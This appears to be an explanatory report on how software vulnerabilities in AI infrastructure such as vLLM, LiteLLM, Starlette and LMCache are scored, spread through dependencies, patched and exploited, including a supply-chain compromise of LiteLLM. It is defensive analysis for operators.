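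By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

Other organisations count far fewer exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers found 127 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2025, less than a third of VulnCheck's number. They counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck draws on many more sources, 79 of which were the first to report an exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. Its list also includes many flaws in WordPress plugins.

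The ratio also depends on how many flaws researchers disclose. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. When disclosures rise faster than attacks, the exploited share falls even if companies face as many attacks as before. VulnCheck's ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but its count of newly exploited flaws rose 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

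Datadog's finding that 40% of services have an exploitable flaw is compatible with attackers exploiting only a small share of known flaws. If attackers picked 1% of flaws at random, a service with 50 known flaws would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one that they exploit. Attackers don't pick at random, though, and tend to favour widely used software. Datadog also counts flaws with published exploit code as exploitable, and these are much more common than flaws with evidence of real attacks.

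Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products, such as gateways, agents and tools for building models. Calculating the share of flaws in AI products that attackers exploit would also require a count of all disclosed flaws in those products.

### From 885 scanner findings to three urgent repairs

Kapelinski and colleagues used three tools to scan container images for model servers. Together, the tools reported a median of 885 vulnerabilities per image.

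Many of the findings are duplicates. In the Docker Hub data, 141.7 million findings covered 80.7 million distinct pairs of flaw and package. At that rate, the company would have about 504 distinct pairs. A flaw that affects two packages still counts twice, because the company may have to update both.

About 5.2% of the Docker Hub findings were critical. At that rate, the company would have 26 critical findings. If Datadog's 18% applied, about five of those would still be critical in context. The remaining steps use invented details.

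| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Findings from three scanners | 885 |
| Distinct pairs of flaw and package | about 504 |
| Rated critical | about 26 |
| Still critical in context | about 5 |
| In code that an outsider can reach | 2 |
| After adding flaws known to be exploited | 3 |

An engineer examines the five flaws. One is in an optional network interface that the company has never turned on. Another is in an archive tool that came with the operating system but that no program on the server uses. The third affects a PyTorch function for loading model files, and the company loads only one model, which it trained itself. The other two are in the web framework that receives every request and the library that decodes customers' images, so the company needs to fix those quickly.

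The engineer also compares all 504 with a list of exploited flaws. One match, rated 7.5, lets an outsider read files on the server. The earlier count excluded it because it was not critical, but attackers are using it and the server's main interface runs the flawed code, so it becomes the third urgent repair.

The choice of list affects this step. Attackers used 61 of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 against VulnCheck's honeypots, but only 12 of those were in CISA's KEV catalogue, according to Garrity. A company that consulted only CISA's catalogue could miss the third flaw.

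These numbers illustrate the process and are not an estimate for a typical model server. The Docker Hub rates mostly reflect operating-system packages, while Datadog's 18% comes from application libraries and is an average over many kinds of service. A production server open to the internet would probably keep more of its critical ratings, because two of Datadog's reductions would not apply to it.

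Rebuilding the image on a current base could remove many of the other 501 findings at once, without a separate investigation of each. In the Docker Hub study, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerability findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

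## How one flawed component reaches many model servers

In January 2026, auditors from the security company X41 D-Sec found a flaw in the web toolkit Starlette while examining vLLM. vLLM's developers did not write Starlette or list it as a dependency, but vLLM installations include it because FastAPI requires it. The flaw let outsiders bypass some authentication checks in programs built on Starlette versions before 1.0.1. Its identifier is CVE-2026-48710, and its discoverers called it BadHost.

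The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises security audits of open-source projects, managed the vLLM audit. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) lists LiteLLM, MCP servers, agent scaffolds and model-management tools among the other affected software. The diagram below, based on SecWest's *BadHost*, runs from Starlette to the programs that depend on it, the opposite direction from the vLLM diagram in the first section.

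```
Starlette
└── FastAPI
    ├── vLLM (model server)
    ├── LiteLLM (gateway)
    ├── many MCP servers
    └── many agent scaffolds and model-management tools
```

If the auditors had asked only vLLM's developers for a repair, every other program in the diagram would have stayed open.

### Getting the fix to the model server

X41 D-Sec reported the flaw to Starlette's maintainer on 4 February, according to its *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026). The maintainer proposed a fix on 1 March and released it in Starlette 1.0.1 on 21 May, 106 days after the report. X41 D-Sec published its advisory the next day. According to nic-lovin's *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, a second researcher independently reported the same flaw in February, so an attacker could plausibly also have found it before the fix.

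Many operators could not install Starlette 1.0.1 without also upgrading FastAPI, because the February release described earlier accepts only Starlette versions below 1.0.0. Anyscale hosts applications built on Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many machines. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) warned customers about such version limits.

FastAPI's developers had dealt with a similar problem in 2024, when a security researcher found a way to stall Starlette. Three days before the Starlette fix came out, they widened the range of Starlette versions that FastAPI allowed just enough to include it, as defnull (2024) described in *CVE-2024-47874*.

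Operators also had to rebuild their container images. On Anyscale's service, even new copies of an application started to handle more traffic contain the old Starlette until the customer deploys a rebuilt image. Companies that ship AI software have to rebuild many images. The record for the flaw in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists 45 repaired Red Hat builds, 32 of them for its OpenShift AI platform.

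vLLM needed a repair of its own. Its check of the operator's access key relied on information that Starlette had reconstructed from the request, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026). On 16 June, vLLM's maintainers published a separate advisory, CVE-2026-48746, because outsiders could use the model without the key. It covers versions from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). Version 0.21.0, released six days before the Starlette fix, is therefore affected.

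Suppose a company runs vLLM 0.21.0 with the February release of FastAPI and Starlette 0.52.1. In May, it upgrades FastAPI and Starlette together and rebuilds its image. In June, it installs vLLM 0.22.0 and the other package versions that release requires. That month, another Starlette advisory describes a flaw that let requests reach functions developers had not meant to expose. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-48817* (2026), Starlette 1.0.1 does not fix the flaw, so the company needs version 1.1.0. If the company's gateway has its own copy of Starlette, that copy needs the same updates.

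An old version number doesn't always mean that the flaw is present. Debian, a Linux distribution, added the fix to Starlette 0.26.1 and 0.46.1, the older versions that two of its releases already used, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-48710*. A scanner that accepts only version 1.0.1 or later would wrongly report Debian's patched copies as vulnerable.

### The dispute over a score of 6.5

Starlette's maintainer gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, a medium severity, according to OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026). The maintainer used CVSS 3.1, which for flaws like this one adds two numbers and rounds the sum up to the next tenth. The first number measures how easy the attack is, and is about 3.9 for any flaw that a stranger can exploit over a network without an account, special conditions or help from a user. The second measures the harm, and is about 2.5 here because the maintainer assumed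 a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability.

The vLLM advisory has the same 3.9 for ease of attack, but it rates the loss of confidentiality and availability as high. This gives about 5.2 for harm and a total of 9.1, which is critical. The whole gap between 6.5 and 9.1 therefore comes from what the scorers assumed an attacker could do after getting past the check. In vLLM, the attacker can use the model. Starlette's maintainer had to choose a single value for thousands of programs that do different things.

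OSTIF argued that the Starlette rating "severely understates the severity of the bug downstream". SecWest agreed and added that the maintainer had released the fix quietly, without warning the projects that depend on Starlette. X41 D-Sec had evidence for a higher rating. It searched popular open-source projects and found several with checks that an attacker could bypass. In some cases, the attacker could then run code on the machine.

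According to SecWest, the discoverers consider the flaw critical, but X41 D-Sec's own advisory rates it 7, at the bottom of the "high" range. That score uses CVSS 4.0, which separates harm to the flawed program from harm to other systems. X41 D-Sec recorded no harm to Starlette itself, high harm to the confidentiality and integrity of the systems around it, and that an attack works only under certain conditions. This assessment describes the flaw better than the one that produced the 6.5, but its score is only half a point higher.

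Starlette's maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, replied in *CVE-2026-48710* that the vulnerability came from the way developers had built and deployed their applications. Starlette always sent each request to the correct part of the program, and damage occurred only if the application made its own access decisions in a fragile way. Trylesinski argued that such checks can also fail for several reasons unrelated to this bug. A content delivery network, load balancer or other server in front of the application would stop the attack if it rejected malformed requests.

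Trylesinski objected to the disclosure process too. X41 D-Sec first set a deadline of about a month, although the maintainers have full-time jobs and work on Starlette in their free time. It withdrew the deadline when they complained. Near the end, it suggested publishing the advisory before a fix was available, which would have told attackers about the flaw before users could patch it.

Trylesinski agreed with OSTIF that Starlette's maintainers should fix the problem, even though they believed it was in other people's code, because otherwise thousands of projects would each have had to secure themselves.

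A front-end proxy protects some model servers but not others. vLLM's maintainers already recommend a filtering proxy, so operators who follow that advice probably had some protection before anyone knew about the flaw. OSTIF reports that common proxies reject the demonstration attack by default, though it advises operators to check their own settings. SecWest notes that research and evaluation machines often have no proxy, and that people on an internal network can often connect to them directly. No public survey shows how many vulnerable servers had a proxy.

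The rating may also have slowed patching. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) blamed the medium score for poor patch rates. OSTIF published a fuller account on 26 May, five days after the fix came out, because it was worried about slow uptake. Neither gave figures, and patching would have been somewhat slow anyway because of the FastAPI limits and the need to rebuild images.

The score of 6.5 is defensible for Starlette alone, but operators of vLLM or LiteLLM should give it little weight because it leaves out almost everything that determines how much damage the flaw can do on their machines.

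### A LiteLLM flaw that no longer needed a login

LiteLLM had a separate flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in a feature for testing connections to MCP servers. It let someone with a valid gateway key run commands on the gateway's machine. According to Open Source For You, the flaw's CVSS score is 8.7. Needing a key limited the danger, since an attacker would have to steal one or already be a user.

On 1 June, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that the Starlette flaw removed the login requirement. They reported in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) that an outsider could run commands on gateways that used LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with Starlette 1.0.0 or older, then read the provider keys stored there. They rated the combination's severity 10.0, the maximum.

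The change in score follows from the CVSS 3.1 formula. A network flaw that does the greatest possible harm to one program scores 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 9.8 if not. A score of 10.0 also requires harm outside that program, which fits a gateway that holds the keys to other companies' services.

Each original rating was reasonable for its own package. But LiteLLM's rating was based on a working login check, which depended on Starlette, and Starlette's rating did not reflect what LiteLLM kept behind that check. An operator fixing flaws from the highest score down could have left the one rated 6.5 until last.

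Operators need both the LiteLLM and Starlette updates. LiteLLM 1.83.7, which fixed the command flaw, came out on 8 May according to Horizon3.ai, 13 days before Starlette 1.0.1. A gateway with only the LiteLLM update could therefore still let outsiders bypass its login checks.

On 27 May, CISA recorded no exploitation of the Starlette flaw and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026). By early September, CISA had recorded active exploitation, reversed its view on automation and added the flaw to the KEV catalogue with a note about the LiteLLM combination, though the CVSS score was still 6.5.

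### The same flaw in different systems

For many applications, though, even 6.5 is too high. Anyscale told customers on 28 May that the flaw added little risk to typical applications that use Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests, and have no authentication of their own. Anyscale checks each caller's token before the request reaches the customer's code, and the flaw doesn't affect that check. These applications have no further check for an attacker to bypass.

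Such an application may still be poorly protected, but the flaw does not make it less secure. Anyscale advised updating anyway, because a developer might later add a check that the old version of Starlette would undermine. It called the update urgent for internet-facing applications that themselves guard particular functions, such as an administration page or the tools of an MCP server.

Red Hat's ratings also vary by product. *CVE-2026-48710* gives a general rating of moderate but a low rating for several products that contain Starlette.

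| System | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training models with Kubeflow | Low (Red Hat) | Starlette came with a tool for recording results, and nothing in the image answers outside requests. |
| OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant for administrators | Low (Red Hat) | The product authenticates users by a method that the flaw does not affect. |
| Ray Serve application with no authentication of its own | Low added risk (Anyscale) | There is no check inside the application to bypass. |
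| Internet-facing Ray Serve application that guards its own administration page | Urgent (Anyscale) | An outsider could reach the page. |
| vLLM from 0.3.0 to before 0.22.0 | 9.1 (GitLab) | An outsider could use the model without the access key. |
| LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with old Starlette | 10.0 (Horizon3.ai) | An outsider could run commands on the gateway. |

To rate this flaw for a particular stack, an operator has to know how the program checks its callers, what that check protects, whether the program sits behind a proxy, and which other flaws the machine has. Datadog's adjustments for context would not have helped because they only lower a score, so a flaw that starts at 6.5 can never become critical, whatever else is installed.

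The opposite mistake would be to treat every copy of Starlette as if it were in a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway. Most scanner findings are probably more like the training image, since few flaws stay critical once analysts consider the systems they are in. A practical compromise is to start with the machines that hold keys, model weights or users' data, and to review every flaw in the code that checks their callers, including those rated medium severity.

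### The shape of the dependency graph

How many programs a flaw can reach depends on where the flawed package sits in the network of dependencies. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 54,393 packages by searching PyPI and npm for keywords, then used the model DeepSeek-V3 and manual review to discard those unrelated to language models. This left 13,486 packages, 10,354 from PyPI and 3,132 from npm, with 28,704 dependencies between them.

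Their dependency trees run in the same direction as the Starlette diagram, from a package to everything that depends on it. The median tree has two packages, one of which uses the other. A few very large trees, the largest with 5,205 packages, raise the average to 91.

About 99.3% of packages have fewer than five direct dependents, but the OpenAI client library has 1,891, the data-analysis library pandas has 1,864 and transformers has 1,043. The five most widely used packages account for 37.3% of all downstream dependency chains. These packages are the obvious starting point for an attacker who wants a flaw that works against many targets, or for an auditor with a small budget.

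Hu and colleagues also traced 180 known flaws through the graph, counting the affected packages at each step away from the source.

| Layer | Average number affected | Median number affected | Largest number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

Judging by the medians, a typical flaw spreads to far fewer packages than the averages, which are in the hundreds. At the second layer, half of the flaws affect five packages or fewer, but flaws in hubs such as transformers raise the average. The largest number at that layer, 1,043, is also the number of packages that depend directly on transformers. Layer 1 may therefore be the packages that contain the flaw, and layer 2 their immediate users.

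The researchers' main example is CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in versions of transformers before 4.36.0 that involved unsafe handling of outside data. It could reach 16 packages at the first level and 1,336 downstream, about a tenth of the packages in the graph. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these packages may never run the flawed code. Anyone who installs one of the 1,336 packages today may get a newer version of transformers without the flaw.

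BadHost illustrates the difference between reach and harm. Under Hu and colleagues' method, the Kubeflow training images and a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway would each count once.

The graph may also miss packages like Starlette, a general web toolkit, because the researchers tried to exclude general-purpose tools, although pandas remained. The study is good evidence that dependence is concentrated in a few hubs, but it probably understates how much AI software relies on the same ordinary web frameworks and operating-system libraries.

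Many packages also reach a program by more than one route. Hu and colleagues found 35,667 cases of a "diamond", in which one package depends on two others that both depend on a fourth. If a scaffold uses one library that accepts Starlette 1.0.1 and another that does not, the second library prevents the whole installation from getting the fix.

### Copied code that no dependency list records

Flaws can also spread between model servers when developers copy code. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models. The framework accepted network messages without authentication and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it is unpacked, so an attacker who could send it a message could take control of it.

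*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the Oligo team then found nearly identical handling in several other model servers. One file in SGLang opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM" and contains the same unsafe steps. Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server. Lumelsky named the pattern ShadowMQ after ZeroMQ, the messaging library these programs use.

ZeroMQ appears in the dependency lists, but the flaw was in how the projects used it, so updating ZeroMQ would not have removed it. The lists also don't record that SGLang contains code from vLLM. A scanner using the vLLM advisory would flag copies of vLLM but miss SGLang. Hu and colleagues' graph also omits such connections because it includes only declared requirements.

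Each project had to make its own repair. The table gives the position in November 2025, when Oligo published its report.

| Project | Repaired | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | May 2025 | Replaced the old engine with a safe one as the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | May 2025 | Added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key |
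| Modular Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete | Fixes covered only part of the problem |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No | Still vulnerable |

Eight months passed between the first fix and the last complete one. The Starlette maintainer's single release was available to every project at once, although each still had to adopt it. When code had been copied, someone first had to notice that a second project had the same flaw. Meta's advisory, public from October 2024, would not have alerted an SGLang operator because it named a different product.

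Severity scores were also inconsistent here. The Meta flaw has two CVSS scores, 6.3 and 9.3, according to The Hacker News (2025), and NVIDIA's version of the same mistake scored 9.3. Lumelsky describes the flaws in the two unrepaired projects as known problems without CVE identifiers, so tools that rely on CVE records cannot warn anyone about them.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and reported that some clearly belonged to model servers in production. That count is an upper limit on the number of vulnerable connections, and the true number is probably much lower, because many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ and an open connection doesn't show that the software behind it unpacks messages unsafely. Model servers generally use these connections for traffic between their own parts, so operators can remove most of the danger by keeping that traffic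 on an isolated network, as vLLM's maintainers advise, even if they don't know which project copied code from which.

Lumelsky attributes the copying to how model servers are developed rather than to carelessness. Developers compete on speed, borrow designs that perform well and seldom find warnings about unsafe functions in the documentation. Coding assistants may add to the problem by repeating common examples, much as the models tested by Wang and colleagues repeated old version numbers. Copied code is harder to find than an outdated version number, which can be looked up, because someone has to compare the projects' source files or watch what the software does when it runs.

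## How long flaws stay open, and how soon attackers arrive

A flawed package leads to an intrusion only if an attacker reaches it before the operator replaces it. The time the attacker has, called the exposure window, is the sum of two delays. The upstream delay is the time between a flaw's disclosure and the maintainers' release of a fix, and the downstream delay is the time the operator then takes to install it.

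```
disclosure                fixed release                fix installed
|---- upstream delay -----|----- downstream delay -----|

exposure window = upstream delay + downstream delay
```

If the maintainers release the fix before they disclose the flaw, the upstream delay is zero and the downstream delay starts at disclosure.

The first attack can come at any point on this timeline. During the upstream delay, no fix exists, so the operator can only cut off access to the software or turn off the affected feature. During the downstream delay, the flaw is known and a fix exists, but the operator hasn't installed it. Once the operator installs the fix, new attacks on the flaw fail.

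An operator who upgrades regularly may have no exposure window. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported on 26 October that outsiders could exhaust a vLLM server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. vLLM had already reached 0.30.0 when the report appeared, so operators who had kept up were safe from this flaw, but the window opened that day for anyone still on 0.24.

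The window also understates the danger. vLLM puts out a release every two weeks, so version 0.25.0 probably came out in July. An attacker who compared its code with the previous version's could have found the flaw about three months before most operators heard of it.

### How long fixes and upgrades take

Maintainers had fixed most of the 890 flaws that Liu and colleagues collected by the time of disclosure. For the 28% fixed only after disclosure, the median delay was 25 days. Critical flaws took a median of 15 days. The 3.1% that never received a fix tended to be in less popular projects, with a median of 13,079 GitHub stars, compared with 63,144 for projects whose flaws had fixes.

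One TensorFlow release may strongly affect the 25-day figure. Low-severity flaws make up 17.5% of the collection, and maintainers fixed 73.6% of them after disclosure, which is about 115 of the roughly 249 late fixes. TensorFlow 2.1.4 alone fixed 117 low-severity flaws, so if most of those fixes were late, nearly half of all late fixes share one release date. Without the low-severity flaws, the share fixed after disclosure falls from 28% to about 18%.

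To measure the downstream delay, Liu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for terms such as "security" and "CVE". They found 100 merged changes that addressed a vulnerability, and 79 of these upgraded a dependency. The median time from the release of the fixed version to the merged upgrade was 11 days. Few upgrades took more than about 100 days, and the slowest took 502.

These figures cover only projects that upgraded. All 100 changes came from nine of the 52 projects, and the most popular of the nine had by far the most changes. A project that never upgraded is left out of the calculation, although it should count as a very long delay. If all 52 projects had needed the same upgrade and only those nine had made it, the median delay across all 52 would be undefined, because more than half would still be running the flawed version.

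The situation is probably better than this suggests. Some projects may not have needed an upgrade, and others may have upgraded without mentioning security, which the keyword search would miss. A loose version constraint can also let new installations pick up a fix without a change to the project. But merging an upgrade into a project's code doesn't update users' machines, so 11 days is an optimistic estimate of the downstream delay.

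The study's median of 56.2 months from introduction to disclosure is not part of the exposure window, because it measures how long people take to find and announce flaws, not to patch them. The equivalent figure in an earlier study of Python packages was 39 months. The time before disclosure, which Liu and colleagues describe as an opportunity for attackers, is an opportunity only for those who discover the flaw themselves.

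### From advisory to first attack

On 22 April 2026, someone attacked a honeypot running LMDeploy, a model server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed a flaw in the software. The flaw let outsiders make the server fetch addresses on its private network. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the attacker spent eight minutes looking for other services on that network.

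Sysdig sells tools for monitoring running software, and it operates sensors on several cloud providers to measure how soon attackers try newly published flaws. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, measured how long attackers took to try a flaw in LiteLLM that let outsiders read the gateway's database without a key. The first attempt came after 36 hours and 7 minutes and targeted the parts of the database that hold virtual keys, provider keys and settings. Clark saw nobody use a stolen key and described the event as "not a confirmed compromise".

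The fastest of the three cases involved PraisonAI, an agent scaffold with an older component that accepted requests without authentication. Clark (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-44338* that an automated scanner found the component 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory came out and confirmed that the flaw worked. The scanner did not run any agents. The newest release on PyPI was still vulnerable when Clark wrote, so operators who relied on PyPI apparently had no fix to install when the scanner arrived.

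These times depend on the date they are measured from. Maintainers can publish an advisory on their project's own GitHub page days before GitHub adds it to its global database, which feeds many automated alerts. Sysdig measures from the global listing because there is no easy way to search the individual project pages.

| Software | What Sysdig saw | Time after the project's own advisory | Time after the global listing |
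|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | Attempt against a honeypot | 84 hours 26 minutes | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| LiteLLM | Attempt, with no confirmed compromise | 127 hours 10 minutes | 36 hours 7 minutes |
| PraisonAI | Scan that confirmed the flaw | Clark gives a single publication time | 3 hours 44 minutes |

The last column better shows how long a company has after an automated alert, while the second-to-last better shows how long attackers had the information. In the second-to-last column, the first attempts came after three and a half days for LMDeploy and more than five days for LiteLLM.

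Sysdig sees only the traffic that reaches its own sensors, and it set up the LMDeploy honeypot after the advisory appeared, so someone may have attacked other machines earlier.

Sysdig argues that generative AI has sped up attacks. Nobody had published working attack code for LMDeploy, but the advisory identified the affected file and included the faulty code, which could serve as a prompt for a coding model. This evidence is circumstantial, because a skilled programmer could probably have written the attack without AI in half a day. Leaving these details out of the advisory would also have made it harder for operators to judge whether the flaw affected them.

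Attacks within hours are unusual. Judging by VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers exploited fewer than one in a hundred newly published flaws within 31 days. Some attacks come much later. In August 2026, CISA reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray that had been public since November 2025, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. Operators who had already upgraded to Ray 2.52.0 were safe from the flaw.

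Sysdig also has a commercial reason to publicise its fastest cases. Still, operators can look for the features these three flaws share. Each was in a program that answers network requests, and an outsider could exploit it without a password. Flaws like these are the ones that justify a response within hours, and a company with hundreds of scanner findings will usually have only a few.

### One gateway, day by day

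Suppose a company runs an affected version of LiteLLM, 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, on a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach. It merges the upgrade 11 days after the fixed release, the median in Liu and colleagues' study, and takes three more days to rebuild and deploy its container image. The gateway therefore stays vulnerable for 14 days after the fix is released.

LiteLLM 1.83.7 contains the fix. Horizon3.ai dates that version to 8 May, but Clark was already recommending it on 27 April, so it must have come out by then. The example assumes it was available when LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory. The last two rows are invented.

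| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM's maintainers publish the advisory on the project's own page. | 0 |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database, and the company's scanner raises an alert. | 3.8 |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt. | 5.3 |
| 1 May | The company merges the upgrade. | 11 |
| 4 May | The company deploys the new image. | 14 |

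The upstream delay is zero and the downstream delay is 14 days, so the exposure window is 14 days. Attackers are active for almost nine of them, even though the company takes only the median upgrade time in the study. To finish before the first attempt, it would have had to upgrade within 36 hours of the alert, between Friday afternoon and early Sunday morning.

If LiteLLM's maintainers had taken 15 days to fix the flaw, which is the median for critical flaws, the window would have been much longer, at 29 days, and attackers would have been active for almost 24 of them. A company that took as long as the slowest upgrade in the study would merge the fix in September 2027.

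Blocking outside access is usually quicker than upgrading. If the company had restricted the gateway to its internal network on the evening of the alert, it would have shut out internet attackers before the first attempt, even while still running the flawed version. Clark recommends this restriction for LiteLLM gateways in general.

Installing the fix doesn't stop an attacker from using keys they have already stolen. A provider key works from any machine, so an attacker who copied one on 26 April could still use it after 4 May. Clark therefore advises operators to replace every key on a gateway that outsiders could reach while it was vulnerable, even if there is no sign of theft.

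### LMCache, a flaw with no fix at first

On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in LMCache before a fixed version was available. LMCache is open-source software that stores the results of earlier model computations so that model servers such as vLLM can reuse them. The flaw was in the mode that runs the cache as a separate server, and it let anyone who could connect to that server run code on it without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, first appeared in version 0.3.9, which came out in October 2025, and 0.5.5, the newest stable version at the time of disclosure, still had it. JFrog rated its severity 9.8.

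The mistake matches the ShadowMQ pattern, in which a server uses pickle to unpack messages from anyone who can connect. The first affected version came out five months after vLLM's developers fixed the same kind of flaw in their own code.

By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine, so only some operators were exposed. Operators who want several machines to share a cache have to open it to a network, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers, opened it on every network interface. JFrog advised operators to keep the server on the local machine or a trusted network until a fix was available. A firewall would reduce the risk, but any machine it let through could still run code on the server.

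LMCache 0.5.6 fixes the flaw, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a database entry dated 16 October. The upstream delay was therefore at most nine days. The new version replaces pickle with a safer message format. The cache server and the model servers exchange these messages, so operators probably have to upgrade both together, which could lengthen the downstream delay.

Upgrading may not fix every known flaw in LMCache. vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a listing of published flaws, has four more that affect versions through 0.5.5, all dated 7 October. One, rated 9.3, lets outsiders run commands through a management service if the operator has opened it to a network. The listing shows a patch for JFrog's flaw but not for these four. It may be out of date, because The Hacker News reported that test versions of 0.5.6 already restricted one administration service to the local machine. Neither source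 reports any attacks, but operators should confirm that 0.5.6 fixes these four flaws before they reopen LMCache to a network.

The listing gives JFrog's flaw an EPSS score of 0.7%, low enough for Datadog's rules to downgrade it from critical to high even on a server open to the internet. A company that fixes only flaws still rated critical after such adjustments would have put off fixing this one.

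An earlier, minor flaw in LMCache also became public before operators had a fix. An attacker who already had access to the machine could use it to make the cache return the wrong stored results. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) says the flaw was published on 4 June and that a demonstration attack is public, though no source reports real attacks. GitLab lists no solution and says a proposed fix is awaiting acceptance, but vuln.today lists a patch, so the GitLab entry may be out of date.

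### More reports than maintainers can handle

The day before JFrog's disclosure, a single GitHub user opened six other security reports about LMCache. Many open-source projects now receive reports faster than they can handle them. Maintainers attribute much of the increase to AI models that can search code for flaws with little effort.

*Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes the effect on Valkey, an open-source data store. The project published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, almost four times the monthly rate. It also released nearly three dozen other security-related fixes. A handful of maintainers have to reproduce each report, judge its severity, write the fix, coordinate the announcement and release it for every supported version.

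Even a small shortfall in maintainers' capacity to fix reported flaws can soon cause long delays. If a project receives ten valid reports a month and can fix six, 24 reports are waiting after six months. If the maintainers work through them in order, a new report then waits four months before anyone starts on it. Fixing the most serious flaws first would leave the minor ones waiting even longer.

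Project Glasswing also has a large backlog of unfixed flaws. In the project, Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted AI model to find flaws in their software. A VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

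The count of 4,866 measures the maintainers' queue, not the number of known flaws operators are exposed to, and is weak evidence about how many systems attackers can enter. When a flaw has only been reported privately, the exposure window has not yet opened. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed.

Flaws waiting in the queue become more dangerous if someone else finds them. Three researchers independently reported the same bug in a rarely used feature of Valkey within two weeks, and two had independently found the Starlette flaw. If cheap tools help several researchers find the same flaw within weeks, they could help an attacker find it too, so keeping a flaw secret during a long repair offers less protection than it used to.

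Olson and colleagues are responding by searching for bugs themselves, releasing fixes faster and reconsidering what counts as a vulnerability. Valkey used to assign CVEs even to bugs that let a logged-in user crash the server with a malformed command, though such a user can usually delete the data anyway. If other projects also stop assigning CVEs to such bugs, counts of known flaws will fall without the software becoming any safer.

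## When the update itself is malicious

Installing updates quickly fixes known flaws sooner, but it also makes a company more likely to install a malicious release. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines that ran them. Companies that automatically installed the newest version were at risk, unlike those that stayed on an older one.

### From a security scanner to a gateway

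The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March and published a malicious version of it.

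LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest Trivy without pinning a version or checking the file's hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. It therefore installed the malicious version, which copied credentials from the pipeline.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed two other weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included the credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that distribute LiteLLM's container images. They were also static, meaning they kept working until someone changed them.

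At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. FutureSearch, the company that reported the malware, found no matching release for either version in LiteLLM's public code repository. The repository did not contain the malware, so a developer who reviewed the code there before upgrading would not have found it.

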